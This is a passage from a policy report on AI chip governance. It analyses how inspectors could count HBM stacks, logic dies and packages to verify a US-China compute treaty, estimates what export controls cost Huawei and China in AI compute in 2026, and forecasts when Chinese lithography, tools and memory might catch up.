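With the first three, inspectors would check whether an operator's declared work accounts for all the computing its chips could have done. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade these technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems, and they cannot tell how well the methods that rely on people would work. Their scheme treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, because inspectors can install sensors only at sites they know about.

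Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found that most of the detail concerns chips already under supervision. They expect an agreement to fail first at finding hidden chips. They do not analyze how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Another reason to count chips at the factory is that the methods are closer to ready. Ansari rated 20 hardware measures and judged that governments could already use physical inspections and restrictions on chipmaking tools. A chip registry would take engineering work but no new science. Meters inside chips and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model would suit a treaty better, but they still need basic development.

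### Comparing the stages

The table compares the main places to put inspectors. The number of fabs comes from Ansari and the number of data centres from an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

| Stage | Sites to watch | What inspectors count | Warning before a chip ships | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV and immersion DUV tools | ASML for EUV; ASML and Nikon for DUV | Machines and major parts | Many months | Hundreds of DUV machines already in China |
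| Leading logic fabs | Fewer than two dozen below 14 nm in 2023 | Wafers and dies | About ten weeks | The same lines make phone and server processors |
| HBM plants | Those of three large makers, and CXMT | Stacks | About eight weeks | AI chips that use no HBM |
| Packaging lines | TSMC and a handful of other firms, some of them Chinese | Finished packages | Eight weeks or less | New lines are fairly cheap and easy to build |
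| Data centres | Roughly 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts | Chips and the work they do | None | Small or hidden sites |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) plants look like the best single place to track AI chip production. There are few of them, their product can be counted in separate units, and nearly all leading AI chips need it. Monitoring chipmaking tools would give the earliest warning but a poor count of AI chips, since a deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine may only ever be used to make phone processors.

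Packaging is a good stage for a chip registry when the companies cooperate. It is a weaker choice against a state that intends to cheat, because the state could add a secret packaging line fairly cheaply. But that line would be useless without parts, so inspectors who had counted all the memory stacks and logic dies would not need to find it.

### Counting chips from memory stacks

Suppose a country declares that its factories received 10 million HBM stacks in a year. Every chip it makes uses eight, as Nvidia's B200 does, and 90% of packages work. Then:

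most chips it can make = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

10,000,000 × 0.9 ÷ 8 = 1,125,000 chips

A declaration of 1.1 million chips would be consistent with the reported stacks and yield. If inspectors find 1.3 million, somebody has hidden some stacks or misreported the yield. The table shows how errors in the declaration would loosen the limit.

| What is really true | Most chips | Extra chips |
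|---|---|---|
| The declaration is correct | 1,125,000 | 0 |
| There were 1% more stacks | 1,136,250 | 11,250 |
| 500,000 stacks were left over from earlier years | 1,181,250 | 56,250 |
| 95% of packages work | 1,187,500 | 62,500 |
| All three errors together | 1,258,750 | 133,750 |

A 1% error in the chip count, respectable in most factory audits, could hide 11,250 chips with about as much computing power as 25,600 H100s. At half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips about 15 months. How accurate the count must be therefore depends on the treaty's limit.

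Low yields make the count harder. If CXMT started enough material for four million stacks and reported a 25% yield, close to its reported yield in October 2026, it would declare one million working stacks. If the true yield were 30%, it would have another 200,000 undeclared stacks, enough for 22,500 chips. At SK Hynix's yield of about 70%, understating the yield by the same five points would hide only about 71,000 stacks for every million declared. Inspectors would have to watch CXMT destroy its failed stacks, or at least count them.

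Chip design matters too. If the country switched to chips with six stacks, like the H200, its 10 million stacks would be enough for 1.5 million chips, a third more than before, but those chips would have about 40% less computing power in total because a B200 does more computing per stack. Inspectors who want to limit computing power should therefore base the calculation on whichever available design does the most computing per stack, and revise it when a new one appears.

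Some AI chips use no HBM, so this calculation does not include them. The American designers Cerebras and Groq have built chips that keep their data in memory on the logic die. Graphics cards use another kind of memory and can also run AI models, though less efficiently. A strict limit on HBM would give developers a reason to improve such chips. To cover them, inspectors would also have to count logic dies at the foundries and identify those meant for AI. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognize AI dies with current designs, because these dies have large blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices.

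### When memory stops limiting output

An HBM count remains valid after the shortage ends, but it becomes less informative. Suppose memory makers deliver 15 million stacks a year, but there are only enough logic dies for a million working chips. The stacks would allow almost 1.7 million chips. Inspectors could not tell from the HBM figures whether the other 700,000 or so chips existed.

Counting logic dies as well as HBM stacks solves much of this problem, because the number of chips with HBM cannot exceed the lower of the limits set by the two counts. In the example, the dies set a limit of one million chips, and the estimate stays accurate. If dies later became plentiful and memory scarce again, the stack count would set the limit. A monitor that counts both parts does not have to predict the next bottleneck, which export officials have found difficult to do.

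The surplus HBM stacks would still be a danger. A million working chips use about 8.9 million stacks, counting those lost in failed packages, so about 6.1 million would be left over. A country that stored them could leave the agreement and turn them into chips as soon as it had the dies. Inspectors could keep the stock under seal, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material, using more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. The draft also lets the United States and China jointly cap the production of AI chips to prevent such a build-up, and a similar cap on HBM would prevent this stockpiling.

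### Chips already in use

Factory inspections don't cover the chips that companies and governments already own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located just 15% of all chips.

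Large data centres are fairly easy to find. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The coolers for 1,000 H100s resemble those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Chips are also harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because, as Ansari notes, they are not radioactive.

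The draft agreement would deal with the largest sites first. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The deadline for the smallest covered clusters would be two years. Much of the enforcement inside each country would rely on police and tax-style reporting rules, helped by sales records, whistleblowers and payments to owners who came forward.

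These deadlines are short enough for the smallest cluster in each group but too long for the largest. A hundred H100s would need 117 days to reach the training limit, so inspectors arriving by day 100 would catch the run in time. A site with 900 would need only 13 days and could finish seven banned runs before the deadline. Its owner would have to report the site on the first day, but an owner planning a banned run probably wouldn't.

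If inspectors count every new chip, the hidden stock stops growing and loses value as its chips age and break. But better algorithms let the remaining chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 90,000 at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, though that research may be harder to police than the chips.

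Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are 100,000 to a million smuggled H100s in China, a range that includes Epoch AI's central estimate. The Chinese government might not know where they all are either, so even an honest declaration could be wrong, and the US government would have trouble telling whether an error was deliberate.

### Secret plants and spare parts

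Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could now build a secret fab for leading AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex. Satellites can spot the construction, and a fab's electricity use helps show whether it is running. A known plant with secret output seems a more realistic worry. A treaty would have to open Huawei's secretive factories to inspectors, as well as SMIC's.

Memory plants are particularly hard to monitor because HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same production lines. CXMT used only about 2% of its wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, so shifting another 2% from ordinary DRAM would have doubled its HBM output. A count of wafers entering the plant would not reveal the change. The two products diverge only at the etching and stacking steps, so inspectors would do better to count there, including at any outside firms that do the stacking.

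An agreement that counted only new production would miss stockpiled parts, even if its count were perfect. At the end of 2024, China had stockpiled enough HBM stacks and TSMC dies for more than a million chips. The draft requires a register of chip clusters within 120 days, and it would need a similar one for loose stacks and dies. It already counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts from them without permission.

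### Trade secrets and Taiwan

A treaty between the United States and China might put Chinese inspectors inside TSMC and SK Hynix, and American inspectors inside SMIC and CXMT. Each side would worry about spying. The Bucy report's warning about know-how applies here, since production engineers posing as inspectors would be well placed to collect that know-how.

Inspectors could avoid much of this by staying at the plant's gates. They would count the wafers and materials going in, the good parts coming out, and the failed parts sent for shredding. These counts would let them calculate the plant's yield, which competitors would value, but not learn how the plant achieved it. Checking that a sealed box holds the declared type of die would be harder. Inspectors might open a few boxes at random and compare the contents with a sample that both governments had approved.

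Monitoring TSMC's most important plants poses a diplomatic problem because they are in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Taiwan's three-way arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, under which Taiwan accepts the agency's inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Factory counts would be easier to accept than the remote off-switches in some proposals. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any device that lets a few producing states turn off their computers.

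### Timing and official interest

Interest in an agreement grew in 2026 but stayed general. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security the same month, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web noted that the Paris Call provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common risk limits.

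Ansari warns that delay is risky because meters inside chips could take six to eight years to develop and deploy widely, while the concentration of chipmaking that makes them enforceable might fade by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic estimate. Factory inspections depend less on that concentration because if China builds more plants and has agreed to open them, inspectors have more sites to visit but can still count the output.

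Scher and Thiergart note that export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to join. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, with more plants, lower yields and more secrecy, which would make a later count of chips less reliable. Unlike CoCom, which ran on a gentlemen's agreement among allies, a compute treaty would have to convince rivals, and they would argue most about China's new plants.

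## How much AI compute the controls cost China

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and may make 1.5 million in 2026. To work out what export controls cost China, an analyst also has to estimate what it would have made without them, which nobody can observe. The usual method is to remove one control, leave every other stage of the supply chain as it is, and recalculate:

cost of a control = output without the control − output with it

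Analysts count output in chips or in H100-equivalents. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's performance and the newer Ascend 950 about half.

### Why the costs cannot be added together

Suppose a country can make or buy enough logic dies for five million chips a year and enough HBM for four million (the numbers are invented). One control would cut the logic die supply to two million chips' worth, and another would cut the HBM supply to one million.

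| Controls in force | Logic dies allow | HBM allows | Chips made | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 4 million | 4 million | none |
| Logic only | 2 million | 4 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Memory only | 5 million | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| Both | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |

Measured separately, the losses from the two controls add up to five million chips, more than the country could have made with no controls. Together, the controls reduce output by only three million. The measured effect of each control also depends on the starting point. With both in force, lifting only the memory control would add one million chips and lifting only the logic control would add none, but lifting both would add three million.

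Most published forecasts cover the memory control and assume China's other limits stay in place. They help officials decide about HBM but don't measure how much compute the tool and foundry controls deny China. The loss also depends on sales of finished chips. If Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, they would order fewer Ascends, and a shortage of memory for Ascends would reduce their compute by less.

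### Estimates for 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. They expected that Huawei would make more than five million 910Cs if it had enough memory for all its logic dies. The memory shortage would therefore reduce Huawei's output by at least 4.7 million chips, or about 3.8 million H100-equivalents.

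This is the most direct published estimate of forgone output, but it probably overstates what the HBM rule cost. It depends on good yields at SMIC, and it assumes that China could have bought all the memory it wanted in a year when the world's HBM makers had sold out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, using 52% of the world's HBM. If most of those chips have 288 GB each, then:

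5.9 million Nvidia chips × 288 GB ≈ 1.7 billion GB

1.7 billion GB ÷ 0.52 ≈ 3.3 billion GB of HBM worldwide

5 million Ascend 910Cs × 128 GB = 0.64 billion GB

Huawei would have needed about a fifth of the world's memory supply and would have had to outbid American chip designers for it. With half that much, it could have made 2.5 million 910Cs, or about two million H100-equivalents.

AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that Chinese firms would make about seven million HBM "dies" that year, enough for some 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. The arithmetic works only if the unit is stacks. With eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield:

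7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 612,000 chips

Seven million memory dies would fill only 875,000 eight-die stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips. AI Frontiers modeled the chips on the 910C, which uses eight stacks, so calling them comparable to the H100 is also generous. On paper, 612,000 910Cs would equal about 490,000 H100s.

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues against H200 sales and gives two scenarios for Huawei's chip production. In the median scenario, Huawei makes one million AI chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and two million 950s in 2027. The aggressive scenario doubles those numbers, but Huawei's computing output still falls relative to Nvidia's, from about 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median scenario it falls to 1% by 2027. The aggressive scenario was less extreme than it looked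 in December 2025, because its figure of 800,000 Ascend chips for that year matches Epoch AI's later estimate.

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress. It put Huawei's 2026 output at the computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

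| Estimate for 2026 | Published | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | December 2025 | 1 million | about 650,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive | December 2025 | 2 million | about 1.3 million |
| AI Frontiers, Chinese HBM only | February 2026 | about 600,000 | about 490,000 |
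| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | June 2026 | not given | about 140,000–370,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

All the H100-equivalents except Epoch AI's are conversions from the published figures. The conversions use the paper ratings above and count a B300 as 2.3 H100s, based on 8-bit arithmetic.

In the two cases above where Huawei could buy foreign HBM, it would have made about four million H100-equivalents in 2026 with all the memory it could use, and about two million with half of it. Epoch AI's figure with the controls in place is 880,000, so the HBM rule reduced China's AI compute by roughly one to three million H100-equivalents that year. The low end is slightly too low, because Huawei would probably also have used spare logic dies in chips with slower memory. This gap is a better measure of the controls' effect than Huawei's small output relative to Nvidia's,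 because Nvidia would lead even without the controls.

### Why Epoch AI counts more chips than the 2025 forecast

Epoch AI's count is at least five times the forecast by Patel and colleagues, mainly because it includes chips that do not need Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
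| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Half the chips are 950PRs, which use a type of memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models. Counting the 950PR in H100-equivalents may overstate its worth, because that measure is based on arithmetic performance and leaves out the chip's low memory bandwidth.

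The two estimates for chips with Chinese HBM nearly agree, but partly by coincidence. Epoch assumes a version of the 950DT with four stacks, so 240,000 chips need about 1.2 million stacks if a fifth of packages fail. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to put two million stacks into 910Cs. With fewer stacks per chip, Huawei gets almost as many chips from less memory, though each has over a third less computing power than a 910C.

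Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks some was left. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks that China had stockpiled before the controls took effect, or 10.4 million. Allowing for packaging failures, Huawei then used about 1.5 million on 910Bs and 6.1 million on 910Cs:

10.4 million − 1.5 million − 6.1 million = 2.8 million stacks

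2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 chips

Smuggled memory used in 2025 would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which brings the total to 430,000.

The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's total. Epoch took the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, and converted it to memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in which a Shenzhen broker quotes "about $4,000". If that buys one 24 GB stack, the price is about $167 per gigabyte, and the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory. Distributors probably charged much less than a street broker would in late 2026, so the true volume may lie between the two estimates. Without any smuggling in either year, Epoch's total would fall by 230,000 chips to about 1.27 million.

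### From scarce memory to weaker chips

The stockpile can be used only once, so Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's lead in 2026 then grows from about 25 times to nearly 200 times. Epoch splits this into two factors:

compute gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

The chip estimates for 2026 give ratios close to Epoch's own figures of 73 for total memory and 2.7 for compute per GB. Huawei's 240,000 chips have 96 GB each, or 23 million GB in total, while Nvidia's have about 1.7 billion GB, or 74 times as much. Nvidia gets about 13.5 H100-equivalents of compute from every 1,000 GB and Huawei about 5.3, a ratio of 2.6.

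| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total compute** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **about 71 times** | **about 32 times** |

The forecast for 2028 uses Wang and colleagues' estimate that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million.

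If Huawei had as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Nvidia, the compute gap would shrink from a factor of 200 to 2.7 in 2026, and from a factor of 100 to 9 in 2028. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, memory supply explains about 81% of the gap in 2026 and 52% in 2028.

Epoch AI assumes that HBM will continue to limit the number of Ascends in 2028, so HBM would still be the binding stage. Chip performance determines how much computing China gets from each extra stack of HBM, so the same easing of the HBM shortage would do less to help Huawei catch up.

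Much of the change comes from one future product, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes that it will have 256 GB of memory, although early reports said one terabyte and later ones suggest as little as 192 GB. If Nvidia's total HBM supply stayed the same and it made only Rubin Ultras, one terabyte per chip would cut the 2028 gap from about 100 times to about 25, while 192 GB would increase it to about 130. Nvidia's expected advantage in compute per gigabyte therefore comes partly from better logic dies and partly from putting less memory on each chip during a shortage.

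Huawei could do the same only if SMIC had the wafers to spare.

### More smuggling and faster memory growth

Epoch AI tested whether extra memory could close the gap. In one scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. Its output rises from just under one million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is still 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. It would total about 2.7 billion GB, or some 80% of the HBM the world is making in 2026 by the rough calculation above. Epoch rightly calls the scenario implausible.

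Another scenario assumes very fast growth in Chinese memory production:

2 million DRAM wafers a month × 30% for HBM = 600,000 wafers a month by the end of 2030

Under the faster scenario, China's HBM capacity would be 18 times its level at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output did not grow after 2028, it would be about seven times Huawei's. Some analysts expect China to produce only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month. If the same share went to HBM, Huawei's output would be about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

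Epoch AI describes the 2030 figure as a rough scenario. It assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications, and that HBM remains the limit. The second assumption looks doubtful because of how much silicon Huawei would need. It would take 24 to 36 million Ascend 950s to do as much arithmetic as 12 to 18 million H100s. If SMIC raised transistor density by 20% and performance rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Huawei would still need as much silicon as 20 to 30 million 950s use.

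At the higher of the two defect rates used earlier for SMIC, a wafer yields about 20 of those chips after packaging failures. Huawei would need roughly 80,000 to 125,000 advanced wafers a month, compared with the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for all of SMIC's customers in 2027. At the lower defect rate, Huawei would need about half as many wafers. The scenario is therefore possible only if logic production improves along with memory, and lithography controls could prevent that.

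### Yields, timing and Huawei's share

CXMT's yields have little effect on the 2026 total because so few of Huawei's chips depend on Chinese HBM. If the estimate of 240,000 chips is based on the 25% yield in Wang and colleagues' model, a 20% yield would allow about 190,000 chips and a 30% yield about 290,000. Either change would alter Huawei's total computing output by less than 3%. A 70% yield, like SK Hynix's, would allow 670,000 chips and bring Huawei to nearly 5% of Nvidia's output.

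Two timing assumptions cut Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI treats CXMT's wafer figures as capacity reached at the end of each year, and it allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. The estimate may still be too high, because CXMT was only planning HBM3E production in late October, and wafers started then would not become finished chips until 2027. If Huawei ships no 950DT with Chinese HBM in 2026, its output falls to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

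Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM at 75% in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. If Huawei got only half in 2026, its output of chips with Chinese HBM would fall from 240,000 to about 170,000. This would hurt Huawei much more than China, because other Chinese designers would use the remaining HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations' figures imply that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would add about 75,000 H100-equivalents, which is modest compared with Huawei's total.

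### Software and price

Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as the H100, compared with about 80% on paper. If all Ascend chips fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would amount to about 660,000.

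Software explains some of the difference. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia because it could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Software can also greatly change the output of the same hardware. On one Nvidia system, changing the software raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip.

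Huawei therefore has room to improve without more memory or better factories. Chinese developers short of chips have a strong reason to help, and the 950 supports a programming style closer to Nvidia's. Huawei also plans to link up to 8,192 chips in one system, which could partly make up for the weakness of each chip. But communication between chips remains a problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the bandwidth of Huawei's custom network at less than half that of Nvidia's.

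The shortage also raises the prices Chinese buyers pay. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300. Per dollar, the two chips would then offer equal memory bandwidth, but the B300 would do 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card. At that price, the B300 offers 6.3 times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar, if its own price has not changed.

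### From Huawei's output to China's computing power

Chinese AI developers can also use foreign chips, so their loss differs from Huawei's. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing abroad. Adding Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips would bring the total to about 1.8 million. Huawei's 2026 output would increase that total by almost half.

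Imports could have added far more computing power than they have. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. Those chips would have provided more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output, and the Council calculated that China could not make that much itself until at least 2028 or 2029. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* notes that Chinese companies had received no H200s by mid-May. The roughly 20,000 reported in August add about 2% to Huawei's output.

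Without any controls on finished chips, China might have regained its earlier place among Nvidia's customers. The Council on Foreign Relations says Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue there before the controls. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be:

23 million × 20–25% ≈ 4.6–5.8 million H100-equivalents

That is more than the most compute China is likely to have lost because of the HBM rule. The estimate is uncertain because American cloud companies now spend about seven times as much on data centres as Chinese ones, though the Council attributes that gap mainly to China's lack of chips. The two losses should not be added together, because Chinese companies with millions of Nvidia chips would have bought fewer Ascends.

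Chinese developers make up for some of the loss by renting chips abroad, but none of the production estimates include this. If a Chinese developer rented 50,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, it would gain about 114,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much compute as all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would provide. The rule on remote access that took effect in November may reduce such rentals, but there is no reliable estimate of how much compute Chinese developers rented before then.

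These calculations also assume that China would have invested as much in chipmaking without the controls. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that the controls push China to build up its own chip industry. If so, SMIC and CXMT would have had less capacity without them, and calculations that use their present capacity overstate how many chips China would have made itself. The error is probably small for Chinese HBM in 2026, because production has barely begun. It could be large by 2030, because the shortage gives Beijing a reason to pay for much of the memory capacity in Epoch AI's fast-growth scenario.

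## Ranking the stages by how long allied control may last

China may need only a few years to make enough HBM for itself, and perhaps until 2040 to replace EUV lithography machines.

Forecasts of these dates often disagree because they refer to different milestones. A laboratory can make one working chip on a new machine many years before a factory can run such machines all day at a competitive yield. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial production using EUV began only in 2019.

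### When China might build its own lithography machines

China's leading EUV project, which Reuters described in December 2025, is a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers helped build it, partly from components of older ASML machines. According to Asia Times, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It still had not made one by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* gives 2028 as the official target for working chips, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

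A Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, has shown a separate 15-watt EUV light source and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that this performance falls far short of what chipmakers need, and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade.

China is further along with immersion DUV. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. Chinese manufacturers plan to ship about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, according to RANE's *China mass production of immersion DUV lithography machines begins* (2026). Fedasiuk and Torres estimated for the American Enterprise Institute that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion machines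 from ASML in 2024 alone. At 20 a year, Chinese toolmakers would need about four and a half years to match the 2024 imports.

The Chinese machines are also less capable. According to Tom's Hardware, in *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*, the best of them, from the Huawei-linked company Yuliangsheng, is comparable to a 2008 ASML design for 32 nm-class chips. Getting below 10 nm would take redesigned machines and several more years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that China's flagship machine uses lenses from Zeiss, which also supplies ASML.

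AI Futures Project forecasts volume production by comparing China's progress with ASML's. One of its methods matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML then needed. It judges that China's 2025 immersion prototype resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm work eight years later, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that:

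2025 + 8 = 2033

2025 + 11 = 2036

For EUV, the same method gives 2037–2039. A second method measures how long the whole industry took to go from first development to commercial production, and adds that time to the date China's effort began. It widens the ranges to 2032–2038 for immersion and 2037–2044 for EUV.

| Milestone | Date | Whose forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| First chips from the EUV prototype | 2028, or more realistically 2030 | Official target and project insiders |
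| Commercial EUV light source | 2029–2031 | Langdao Silex, October 2026 |
| Fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV | By 2030 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 |
| Trial run of a fully Chinese 7 nm production line | By 2030 | Target proposed by Chinese academics and executives |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips, at commercial scale | 2032–2038 | AI Futures Project |
| EUV for 5 nm chips, at commercial scale | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |

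Most of these dates are compatible, because the early ones concern prototypes and trial runs. Announcements from China also deserve some skepticism. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that local governments and companies exaggerate their progress to win money and recognition from Beijing.

The late dates are based on the history of one company, ASML. Chinese engineers can avoid ASML's mistakes, such as its early use of xenon in the light source. They can also take apart imported machines, hire ASML's former staff and use AI systems that ASML never had. A state fund plans to invest $48 billion in chips, including lithography. The industry method probably overstates the delay too, because for part of those decades chipmakers had no commercial need for 7 nm chips.

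Other differences suggest a later date. ASML relied on world-leading suppliers and the most advanced chipmakers, while Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals used even in older DUV processes. According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion developing EUV.

### Other tools: large gains in the easier types

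Chinese toolmakers have advanced much faster outside lithography. CSET calculated shares of world sales from company revenues in 2024:

| Tool type | United States | Japan | Netherlands | China | China's gain since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 59% | 29% | – | 11% | 9 points |
| Deposition, all types | 61% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 6 points |
| Lithography, all types | – | 17% | 79% | Negligible | Negligible |
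| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | 65% | 15% | – | 7% | 4 points |

The shares behind these averages vary widely. China had 69% of world sales of testers for simple chips, but under 1% of sales of tools for atomic layer deposition, which builds up the extremely thin films that advanced chips need.

Chinese companies' share of their home market is higher. Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS put it at 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, compared with 35% for all tools in 2025. CSET's data suggest lower shares in 2024. If Chinese toolmakers sold only at home that year, and China bought 42% of each type of tool, as it did of all tools together, their home shares would have been about 26% in dry etching and 17% in deposition. Their shares may have risen a lot in a year, or the two sources may count different things.

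Nobody seems to have published an estimate of when China could replace all these tools. The overall domestic share rose by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it would reach 100% in 2032. Growth will probably slow before then, because most of the gains so far are in equipment for older chips.

### When Chinese memory and packaging might catch up

Forecasts for Chinese HBM have tended to be too early. In September 2025, Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* relayed a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT might start mass production in 2026 and cut its lag behind Samsung and SK Hynix to two years. Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* predicted HBM3E in 2027 and a lag of three to four years. By October 2026 CXMT was preparing only limited production at low yields, so Wang's date looks closer.

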